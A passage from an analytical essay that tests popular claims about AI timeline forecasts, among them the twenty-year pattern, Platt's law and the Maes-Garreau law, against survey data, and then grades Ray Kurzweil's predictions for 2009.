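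Some of that excess may come from Armstrong's use of midpoints. If a grader reads a deadline 30 to 50 years away as a range starting from the present, its midpoint falls in the 15-to-25-year band. The database also contained duplicates and repeat predictions by the same people, which make a cluster look better supported than it is.

Armstrong's recount for Grace's 2016 correction used AI Impacts' cleaned data, which avoids both problems. The last column shows the counts that best fit his rounded percentages.

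| Group | Lead time of 10–25 years | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 7 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 6 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 7 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 1 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 21 of 58 |
| *Even logarithmic spread* | *31%* | *18 of 58* |

The overall share is still 36%, but the band is now 50% wider, and the baseline accounts for most of that share. The difference of three predictions in 58 could easily be due to chance. AI researchers outside AGI fall slightly below the baseline. AGI researchers are the most concentrated group, with seven of their thirteen predictions in the band, but chance alone would produce that result about 7% of the time.

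Armstrong read the same numbers differently. He thought every group except "others" still clearly predicted 10 to 25 years more often than other dates. That fairly describes his chart, which had bars five years wide. But if predictions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each five-year bar would also contain more of them at short distances than at long ones, so the tendency doesn't need a special explanation.

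The baseline is only an illustration, and its end points are arbitrary. If the scale runs to 500 years instead of 100, the expected share of predictions between 10 and 25 years away drops to 20%, and 36% looks high again. The baseline also fits the distant predictions badly, since it puts only 10% of predictions more than 75 years away and the recount found 22%. It does show that a band this wide would contain roughly a fifth to a third of all predictions even if nobody had a motive for choosing it. It doesn't show that people choose dates the way the baseline assumes, or that nobody favours twenty years.

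### Whether lead times stayed the same

The "always" in this claim needs a different test. Lead times would stay level if everyone kept saying "twenty years", but would shrink by one year each year if everyone had the same fixed date in mind.

AI Impacts found that lead times, the number of years between a prediction and the date it gives for AI, have stayed roughly level. In its cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its lead time was 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The share of predictors who expected AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between predictions made before 2000 and later ones, a gap AI Impacts considers fairly likely to happen by chance.

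This is weak evidence for "always", as AI Impacts itself points out, because people made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another. A few very distant dates can also dominate a correlation, so there could be a real drift in the less distant predictions even though the correlation is only 0.13.

The oldest statements don't fit a constant lead time. Six predictions from before 1980 all had lead times below the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. But six is a small sample, and AI Impacts may have noticed the group only because it stood out. Other evidence also suggests that the first researchers expected quick success. Muehlhauser cites Hans Moravec's claim that John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, a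 goal Moravec thought plausible at the time. Muehlhauser also quotes a history of the period in which young researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, so a guess of ten years would not have seemed absurd to them.

Published predictions seem to have started with short timelines and moved to longer ones. That direction makes sense, but it conflicts with the claim that AI is always predicted to be fifteen to twenty-five years away.

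### The polls of 1964 and 1972

The predictions discussed so far come from people who chose to publish a date. Polls are a useful check on them, and there are more polls than the 2012 database suggests. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys about HLMI timelines, the first from 1972. It also cites AI Impacts' estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018, so the 95 in the database are about 7% of that number.

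Gordon and Helmer's study came even earlier. They did it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of its work on defence. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The organisers ask people whose answers are far from the majority's for their reasons, and pass these on to everyone else. Eighty-two people took part in six panels, over four rounds about two months apart. Just over half of them worked for RAND or advised it.

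Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel one question about something close to human-level AI, and they revised it twice. The first version was about computers becoming the most significant intelligences on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They replaced this with a question about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

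That is a lead time of 26 years, just outside the range of fifteen to twenty-five. The prediction failed, because no machine could do it in 1990. But RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the study's other predictions came true, including artificial organs.

The panel's full list of developments ran from air traffic control and teaching machines to household robots, and the median date for the whole list was about 20 years ahead. The median was also about 20 years for the space panel, 25 for the science panel and 10 for the weapons panel. Experts in 1964 thus put a typical new technology about 20 years away, and a machine that could pass an IQ test somewhat further. Any habit of saying "twenty years" may therefore have little to do with AI. The study's design probably contributed to these answers, since it covered developments over the next 50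 years, and 20 or 25 years is near the middle of that period.

The 1972 poll fits the pattern less well. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their estimates for human-level intelligence were split roughly evenly among about 20 years, about 50 years, and more than 50 years. It isn't clear whether Michie conducted the poll himself, and he gives few details of how it was done.

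The median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who would have said 35 may have chosen 50. Even so, when Grace wrote in January 2015, almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong.

The 50-year predictions came due in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people would have called ChatGPT an adult human intelligence, so these predictions failed too. But whenever human-level AI arrives, 2022 will have been a closer guess than 1978 or 1985, the dates associated with Minsky and Simon.

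Grace counts 63 respondents to the question in Michie's poll, compared with only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database. Even if all eleven had said "twenty years", the median of the combined group would still be fifty years. Early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism rests on a few people who published dates, and by 1972 most of their colleagues didn't agree with those dates. Nobody seems to have polled researchers in 1960, so it's unclear what most of them thought then.

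In his own article, Michie was hopeful about the near future but cautious about human-level AI. He thought that complete working systems "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He treated the time needed to bring them close to human performance as a separate question, and said there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

A researcher could gain from predicting a distant date for AI as well as from predicting one twenty years away. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss the possible dangers of the technology. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of that meeting, argues that the participants were being disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society. Threats to their funding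 gave them a reason to say this, and saying it let them put off doing anything about the risks. This evidence concerns the ten people at the meeting, not the 67 in the poll.

### When a constant lead time is a mistake

Even if predictors had said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, at least two of the three dates would have been wrong, but the predictors wouldn't necessarily have reasoned badly. A constant lead time counts against them only if the true date stayed the same while they kept moving their predictions later.

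The date of AI's arrival may itself have moved, because it depends on how much money and work people put into AI. A cut in funding can push it back. Forecasters can also have good reason to change their estimates, since researchers who discover that a problem is harder than they thought should predict a later date.

There is even a case in which a perfect forecaster would say "twenty years" every time. Imagine that AI needs a single breakthrough, and that in each year there is the same small chance *h* that somebody makes it. The chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

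(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of a breakthrough, *h*, is 3.4%, the chance of having had none falls to one half after 20 years. Because *h* never changes, someone who knew it exactly would correctly give a median of 20 years in 1960, in 1980 and in 2000. There is a one in eight chance that all three 20-year periods pass without a breakthrough, so that outcome would be unlucky but not remarkable.

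This is an extreme version of the view that AI needs an insight nobody has had yet. The opposite view is that AI is a matter of "grind", Armstrong and Sotala's word for a known amount of work. In that case, twenty years of work should bring AI closer, and a forecaster who still says "twenty years" has to explain why the estimate hasn't shrunk. There may be a good reason, such as the job turning out to be twice as large. But a grader can't tell from lead times alone whether the forecaster had one. The grader also needs to know which obstacles the forecaster expected and whether anyone has since overcome them.

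The example also makes most predictors look better than they should, because its forecaster gives an even chance by a certain year, while most people in the database simply named a date. Those who were sure of their dates can't cite the one-in-eight chance in their defence.

### Platt's law

Another version of the claim is that AI is always thirty years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this Platt's law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), after the writer Charles Platt. According to Yudkowsky, Platt noticed in the 1980s that "thirty years" ended up sounding reasonable to people who forecast strong AI. Yudkowsky thought this was still true in 2020.

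His target was a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a machine comparable to a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, she put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (32 years after her report) and almost 80% by 2100.

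Yudkowsky wrote much of his criticism as an invented dialogue. His own character suggests that the model had enough adjustable assumptions to produce the thirty years that people already found plausible. One of these assumptions is that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two or three years.

Yudkowsky also gives the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy a good reply, which *Bio Anchors*, an online page about the dispute, reproduces. The character says that a sound method could point to 2050 no matter when it was used, and could just happen to have been written up in 2020. The character adds that Open Philanthropy's report tries to show that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky's character answers that people keep trying this and it has never worked. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody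 will publish another such estimate that puts AI thirty years away.

The reply is right to test whether the method keeps giving the same date or the same lead time. A method that gives 2050 in 1990, 2005 and 2020 has lead times of 60, 45 and 30 years, so it doesn't follow Platt's law. But Cotra worked out the 1990 and 2005 results in 2020, when she knew how computing had developed. Estimates published in 1990 and 2005 would be much stronger evidence. Applying the method again in 2030 would also help, because Platt's law implies an answer of about 2060 and the reply implies one of about 2050.

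Thirty years roughly describes the middle of the predictions better than twenty does. The median lead time in AI Impacts' data is 30 years, and Grace's summary of later surveys gives 30 to 40. Both rules can be true of the same collection because predictions have a long tail of distant dates. The most common range can be 16 to 25 years while half of the predictors name something beyond 30. But the law fits predictions made before Platt stated it only loosely, as the RAND panel's 26 years and the 50 years in Michie's poll show.

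People also use the two rules for opposite purposes. Critics usually bring up the twenty-year pattern against those who think AI is close. Yudkowsky used Platt's law against an estimate he considered too late, and he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Neither rule justifies moving a forecast earlier or later. If forecasters would have said "thirty years" whatever the evidence, their answer carries no information about when AI will come, and preferring either 2030 or 2150 still requires other evidence.

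### Lead times since 2016

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about HLMI several times since 2016. These surveys track one group's answers over a period of rapid progress. The table compares them with forecasts from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. Lead times are the median predicted year minus the year of the forecast.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median year | Lead time |
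|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (HLMI) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI researchers (HLMI) | 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| AI researchers (HLMI) | 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| AI researchers (HLMI) | December 2024 | 2042 (reported) | 18 years |
| Metaculus | 2020 | about 2070 | about 50 years |
| Metaculus | early 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
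| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | 2050 | 24 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | 2047 | 21 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 and most of those for Metaculus come from 80,000 Hours. The July figure is from Metaculus's own list of questions. AI Impacts reportedly published the result of the December 2024 survey only in September 2026. The three groups answered different questions, so their rows are better read separately than compared. For example, Metaculus's definition of AGI requires some robotic skills, which the panel's definition leaves out. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

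AI researchers didn't follow the twenty-year pattern in 2016 or 2022, when their lead times were about twice as long. Their median date moved by only one year in the six years between those surveys, which is how people answer when they have a date in mind rather than a number of years. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer, which cut the lead time from 38 years to 24. That change is too large to fit either the twenty-year pattern or Platt's law, which puts AI 30 years away.

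The researchers' recent answers fall inside the 15-to-25-year band, but the survey series shows that their answers had only just reached it in 2023. Someone who saw only that year's survey could take it as one more case of AI being twenty years away. The 2026 panel's answers also fall in the band, but a single forecast can't show whether its members are repeating a familiar number. If the researchers' lead times are still about twenty years in 2035, the claim that AI is always that far away will be much stronger.

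The break was sharper on Metaculus, where the median forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about six in early 2025, passing through the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range. Between early 2025 and July 2026, the predicted date moved one to two years later, so the lead time stayed at about six years. The date is now receding as the twenty-year pattern describes, but with a much shorter lead time. This hasn't lasted long enough to mean much, and it may reflect a sensible correction after forecasters had brought their date too close.

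The heads of AI companies give the shortest lead times. According to 80,000 Hours, in January 2025 they expected AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. This doesn't fit the explanation that predictors choose dates too distant to be proved wrong during their careers, because most of these people will probably still be in their jobs then. 80,000 Hours suggests that they instead want to promote their work and raise money.

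Forecasters may have motives for the dates they choose, but finding a motive doesn't show that a prediction is wrong, because there is a possible motive for every lead time. A date twenty years away can protect a forecaster's reputation, a nearer one can attract investors, and a more distant one can give researchers an excuse not to deal with the risks.

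## The Maes-Garreau law: AI just before the predictor dies

A wish to be alive when the technology arrives may also influence predictors. That suspicion led to the Maes-Garreau law, Kevin Kelly's claim that most favourable predictions of future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. The law is easier to test than claims about reputation or money, because a predictor's year of birth is usually easy to find.

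### Maes's chart and Kelly's list

The idea began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In 1993 she gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, with whom she had worked as a postdoctoral researcher, described the talk about ten years later in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. According to Brooks, Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their consciousness into a computer (an idea now usually called mind uploading). She plotted their predicted dates alongside the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case.

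Nobody can check this, because Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* lists a text by her, but it is called "Building Artificial Creatures". Brooks doesn't mention how many people were on the chart or how close the two years had to be to count as a match.

If his memory was accurate, the result needs explaining. Suppose that Maes found only five people, and that each had a one-in-six chance of naming a date within five years of their seventieth birthday. If they chose their dates independently, the chance that all five would match is about 1 in 8,000. But five colleagues born around 1950 who all repeated the same forecast for 2020 would also match, and that would be only one coincidence.

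The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while writing *Radical Evolution*, a book about people who expect a technological singularity. The singularity here means the arrival of the first superhuman AI, after which events become very hard to imagine. Garreau extended the idea to other technologies, suggesting that once people can imagine a technology as achievable, they tend to expect it within their own lifetime.

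Kelly turned these remarks into a law. He defined the *Maes-Garreau point* as the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and put it one year before that person's expected death. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates no later than this point.

Kelly's evidence was a chart of all the predictions of the singularity that he and a researcher could find, with the predictors' birth dates. Assuming everyone lived to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime. That is less than the "most" in the law, even with such a generous lifespan. He also admitted he hadn't looked at many predictions of other technologies.

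Readers found serious faults in the list. It gave Nick Bostrom's date as 2004, although he spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. It gave Eliezer Yudkowsky's as 2005, the low end of a range that ran to 2020 and that he had since abandoned. Readers also noticed that Turing and I. J. Good were missing, and suspected that the search had overlooked people who didn't use the word "singularity". Leaving out people with distant dates would make the law look better supported than it is.

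Kelly thought his own generation illustrated the law. He put the average date for the singularity at 2040 and called that year the baby boomers' Maes-Garreau point. But he also assumed that they were born around 1950 and would live about 80 years, which puts the point at 2029 by his definition. His other examples of events expected around 2040 included China's economy overtaking that of the United States, which wouldn't help anyone avoid death.

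### Dates within a lifetime and dates at its end

People use the law to make two claims. The weaker claim, which is closest to Kelly's wording, is that predicted dates fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime. The stronger claim, which is closer to Maes's chart, is that they fall near the end of it.

The weak reading is almost uninformative. Suppose a 45-year-old who can expect to live to 80 predicts human-level AI in twenty years. She would be 65 when it arrived, so her prediction fits the weak reading with fifteen years to spare, whether or not she hopes that AI will save her. A twenty-year prediction about cheaper batteries would fit equally well. Since the median lead time in AI Impacts' data is 30 years, anyone under 50 who gives a typical answer will seem to obey the law.

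On the strong reading, people place AI at the end of their lives, so the lead time should fall by one year for each year of the predictor's age. Under the twenty-year pattern, age should make no difference to the lead time. The table assumes that everyone expects to live to 80.

| Predictor's age | Lead time if AI comes at the end of life | Lead time under the twenty-year pattern | Predictor's age after twenty years |
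|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 50 years | 20 years | 50 |
| 45 | about 35 years | 20 years | 65 |
| 60 | about 20 years | 20 years | 80 |
| 75 | about 5 years | 20 years | 95 |

The two patterns coincide at age 60, so a sample made up mostly of people around that age couldn't distinguish them. The useful evidence comes from the young and the very old, because under the strong reading a 30-year-old would name a date half a century away and a 75-year-old would expect AI almost at once.

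With no other influences on the dates, the correlation between age and lead time would be −1 under the strong reading. Real predictions would scatter, because people misjudge their life expectancy and have other reasons for their dates. If *s* is the standard deviation of the predictors' ages and *e* is the standard deviation of this scatter, the correlation becomes

*r* = −*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

If ages typically vary by 15 years and the scatter is 10 years, *r* is −0.83. If the scatter is 40 years, *r* is still −0.35, but a rule that is typically off by 40 years is too imprecise to be called a law.

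### Comparing dates with expected deaths

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong reading on 55 predictions from the 2012 database for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so zero meant that AI would arrive in the year the predictor was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of zero, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

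A share of 22% is too small for the strong reading to describe most predictors. If everyone predicted AI for the end of their life, with a standard deviation of ten years, about 38% of predictions, or 21 of the 55, would fall in the ten-year window. But 22% isn't obviously low compared with chance. If the differences were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, the window would hold 17% of them, or about nine of the 55, and it would hold twelve or more about one time in five.

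An even spread is a crude standard of comparison, partly because some predictions lie far outside those sixty years. Readers of *AI timeline predictions* more usefully asked how often dates would fall within predictors' lifetimes if ages and predictions were paired at random. The same approach works for the ten-year window around death. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70, everyone expects to live to 80, and predicted waits for AI are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 100 years. About 14% of predictions would then fall within five years of the predictor's death. At that rate, 12 or more of 55 predictions would fall in the window about 7% of the time, so there could be a small real effect. If one predictor in ten predicted AI for exactly the end of their life and the rest ignored their age, the share would be about 22%.

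The sample is too small to settle this. With 12 hits in 55 predictions, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 34%. That range includes the result expected by chance, but it also allows for a sizeable minority of predictors who follow the law. The range is calculated as if the 55 predictions were independent, although several people appear in the database more than once.

Sotala had dealt with repeat predictions in an earlier analysis, posted in the comments on the same blog post, by keeping only each person's first. He assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. Six of the resulting 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Three of those six put AI two or three years *after* the expected death, too late to save the predictor.

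The median predictor in this group of 37 expected AI two years after dying, as one would expect from people of about 50 who typically predict AI in about thirty years. The median therefore doesn't show that each person's date depends on that person's age, as it would have to under the law. Individual predictions vary widely, with the middle half running from ten years before the predictor's death to thirty years after it. Armstrong thought that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to put AI just within their lifetimes, but the same coincidence of age and typical forecast length would explain that too.

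Sotala's assumption about lifespans strongly affects the result. Maes had used 70 years and Kelly 100. Sotala published all 37 differences, so anyone can check how the result changes if every expected death moves earlier or later. The table does this by shifting all the deaths by the same number of years, which is slightly wrong for the few predictors who were already older than the assumed lifespan.

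| Assumed lifespan | AI arrives within the predictor's lifetime | AI arrives within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years (Maes) | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 80 years (Sotala) | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 90 years | 23 of 37 (62%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| 100 years (Kelly) | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

The weak reading fails if predictors are assumed to expect to live to 70, but the same predictions pass easily if the assumed age is 100. The strong reading does poorly at every assumed lifespan, and worst at the long ones that favor the weak reading. Someone who defends the law by assuming that predictors expect to live to 100 therefore gives up most of the evidence that predicted dates cluster at the end of life.

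In a larger count that included repeat predictions, Sotala found that 31 of 65 dates fell before the predictor's expected death and 34 after it. When he counted only first predictions, 19 fell before and 27 after. Both counts include people whose ages he didn't know but who named dates so late that they would obviously be dead by then. The 37 predictions in the table seem to leave such people out, so the table's percentages probably overstate the support for the law.

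Expected age at death depends on sex, country and year of birth, and it rises for people who have already reached an advanced age, so no single lifespan is right for every predictor. The motive to predict AI within one's lifetime also depends on how long the predictors expected to live, which nobody asked them. An enthusiast for life extension might expect to reach 110 and have no reason to predict an earlier date.

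### The correlation with age

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests the law without estimating lifespans. It reports a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and their lead times in the cleaned version of the 2012 database. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but age had almost no relation to the date they predicted. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, or that some other effect is hiding it.

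If all 65 entries in the cleaned database had ages on record, the true correlation between age and lead time could plausibly lie between about −0.26 and 0.23. The range would be wider if some ages were missing. This is enough to exclude the −0.83 expected if people predicted AI for the end of their lives, give or take about ten years, but not a slight tendency to do so or a strong one in a small minority. A few dates centuries away could also hide a relation among the others, and one of Sotala's 37 predictors expected AI 184 years after their own death. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the lead times, would reduce this problem.

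The result fits better with the twenty-year pattern, which implies a correlation of zero. But many other habits, such as choosing a lead time at random, would also imply a correlation of zero, so the result isn't evidence that people favour twenty years in particular.

More recent data give little support to the strong reading. The 2022 survey of AI researchers about HLMI didn't record ages, but it asked how long people had worked in their area of AI. An informal plot of the answers showed almost no relation between experience and predicted dates, with a slight tendency for more experienced researchers to name later ones. Experience is only a rough substitute for age, since people enter the field at different times of life. Still, the strong reading implies that more experienced researchers would show a clear tendency to name earlier dates.

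The 13-year shift in the researchers' median date between 2022 and 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the law, because their life expectancy can't have changed nearly that much in a year.

### Technologies that could save the predictor

The best remaining defence of the law is that these tests covered the wrong technology. As AI Impacts points out, the supposed motive for the predictions is a wish to avoid death. Uploading and the singularity might directly save a person, while a machine that only matches human abilities wouldn't. The law could therefore hold for Maes's uploading enthusiasts but not for AI predictors in general.

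How well this defence works depends on what the predictors thought would follow human-level AI. In Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues thought that people could persuade the first superhuman AI to develop uploading immediately. If a predictor also expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, their dates for the two will be close, and the motive should affect both. But the motive seems unlikely to have influenced Herbert Simon's forecast of which jobs people would have in twenty years. A fair test would separate predictors who expect AI to save lives from those who don't, but the 2012 database doesn't record that belief.

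The evidence on uploading and the singularity is thin. Maes's data are gone, and Kelly's list supports at most a weakened form of the law. A 2011 survey of members of an online forum with a strong interest in AI provides a rough comparison. Their median age was 25, and their median predicted date for the singularity was 2080. An American life table gave a 25-year-old about 52 more years, so the typical member would die around 2063, about 17 years before the predicted singularity. If that member lived to a hundred, as Kelly assumed, they would see it at 94. The survey is only weak evidence against the strong reading, because two medians don't show whether older members named earlier dates.

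*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Some were memory specialists and the rest were contributors to a neuroscience conference. One question was about whole brain emulation, a technology very close to uploading that would reproduce the workings of an entire brain on a computer. The median respondent expected it around 2045 for a tiny worm, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans, when a respondent who was 30 in 2024 would be about 131.

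These neuroscientists didn't expect uploading within their own lifetimes, even though it might have saved them. That doesn't refute Maes, because she chose people who had predicted uploading in public, and people who expect it soon have more reason to make public predictions. Most of her sample could therefore have given early dates even if none of them had let their hopes influence their estimates. The survey also has a selection problem, since only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory specialists responded.

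The median respondent also gave about a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would in principle contain enough information for a successful emulation. This complicates the motive, because someone who accepts that possibility and plans to have their brain preserved doesn't need uploading to arrive before they die. It only has to arrive while the preserved brain lasts, so they can hope to be saved while predicting a date far beyond their own death.

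Maes also noted that the colleagues who hoped for uploading were all men. She suggested that women may feel less desire for this kind of immortality because pregnancy and birth give them a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves. If she was right, the dates women predict for uploading should depend less on their ages than the dates men predict. Auditors can't test this with the 2012 database because, as Armstrong remarked, most of the people in it were men.

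### How a wish could change a date

The wish to survive doesn't by itself explain why anyone would choose the *last* possible moment. A person who wants to be saved should prefer uploading at 50 to uploading at 79, by which time they may have died of an accident or illness. The strong reading makes more sense if people begin with an honest estimate and change it only if it falls after their expected death, making it just early enough to fall within their lifetime.

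Under this version of the motive, predicted dates should be common just before the predictor's death and missing just after it, because people would have moved the later dates forward to within their lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala counted predictions within five years of death in either direction, which combines the excess before death with the shortage after it and could hide the effect.

Sotala's 37 differences allow a rough check. Nine of them fall in the ten years up to and including the expected year of death, and five fall in the ten years after it. The law predicts this direction, but if each of these 14 dates were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in five. Within five years on each side, the predictions split evenly, with three before or at death and three after. These were also predictions of human-level AI, so the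 missing evidence on uploading remains the main problem.

Kelly argued that people predict AI within their lifetimes because the world changes so fast that they find it very hard to imagine life after their own deaths. This should affect predictions of every technology, including unwelcome ones, whereas a wish to survive should affect only predictions of technologies that might help. Comparing the same people's dates for uploading and for a new kind of weapon could separate the two explanations, but nobody seems to have done this.

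AI Impacts treats the law's failure as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI predictions in general. The inference is sound for wishes that depend on the predictor's age, but many wishes don't. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old may both want AI soon because it would be exciting, cure a relative or make their work important. If that wish made everyone's estimate ten years too early, age and lead time would still be uncorrelated.

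AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. But a positive correlation would be hard to interpret. Hope might make people predict earlier dates, but people who already think AI is near might also be more likely to join projects whose members are optimistic about its effects. Fear could also produce early dates, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to warn that it is close. Repeatedly asking the same people both questions, and seeing which answer changes first, would be better evidence than a single survey.

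## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Few people who have predicted human-level AI have also published enough dated predictions about other events for their track record to be graded. The best-known exception is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose work includes a scanner that could read any typeface, a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech recognition systems.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The chapter on 2009, written in the present tense, covers computers, schools, disability, communication, business, politics, the arts, war, health and philosophy. Few of its predictions are about AI itself, but some, such as computers that take dictation or translate phone calls, are milestones toward it.

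Kurzweil based the predictions on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that the capacity and value for money of information technologies grow exponentially along predictable paths. He argues that this happens because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. When one way of computing reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, he expects the pressure for improvement to produce another that continues the trend. The trend may predict the speed of a future chip, but much of the chapter is about what people will do with the chips, which Kurzweil had to predict using his own judgement.

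### Kurzweil's own grades

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. By his count, 102 (94%) were entirely or essentially correct.

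Kurzweil's full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), counts 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His hit rate, including the "essentially correct" predictions, had fallen to 86%, mainly because he now rated 17 predictions only partially correct, up from 3.

Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within the next few years. He had predicted, for example, that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of the human brain. In late 2010 the fastest machine had about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. Kurzweil argues that such delays hardly matter, because he made his predictions by decade and his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. By the same reasoning,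 he would call his vision essentially correct if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, though he predicts that one will pass by 2029.

That is a fair reply to someone who says a machine will never pass the test. It works less well for predictions made ten years ahead, because three years is almost a third of that time. Kurzweil also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum points out that a business that had relied on his dates for speech translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble.

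His critics mostly dispute the predictions he marked fully correct. Many of these are about how widespread something would be, with words such as "commonly", "routinely" or "most", but Kurzweil often treats the existence of a product as sufficient. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and as evidence he cites music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He argues that phones and music players count because they are both "personal" and "computers", even if shops don't sell them as personal computers. That definition is reasonable, but a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket. He also marks as correct the prediction that computers routinely identify their owners from their faces, although he describes face recognition systems as available "even if not widely used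 yet".

Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and his defence of this prediction changed during the year. In January he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already 3D chips. In October he claimed this only for camera sensors and for chips with tiny moving parts. IEEE Spectrum calls 3D chips a niche product and cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would have about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's essay includes a similar forecast of 6% for one advanced type, but he still marks the prediction correct.

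Kurzweil's grades aren't always generous or consistent. He predicted in two places in the chapter that people would create most text by speaking, and he marks one version partially correct and the other wrong. He also predicted in two places that people would commonly use machines to translate speech. He marks this essentially correct under communication and correct under disabilities, citing the same phone app both times. Under communication, he defends himself by saying that he had predicted common use, "not that it would be ubiquitous". Since he gives different marks to near-duplicates when grading his own text, two other graders are unlikely to agree on every item.

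Kurzweil was also building some of the products he predicted. For six of the ten predictions about disabilities, his evidence includes a product from a company he founded, such as a pocket-sized reading machine for the blind that went on sale in 2008. These predictions may well have come true, but they are better evidence of what he could build than of how well he foresaw other people's work.

### The dispute with IEEE Spectrum and Forbes

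John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote the *IEEE Spectrum* article before Kurzweil had released his full analysis. His main complaints were that Kurzweil's clearest successes often weren't original and that most of his other predictions had so many loopholes that they were hard to prove wrong.

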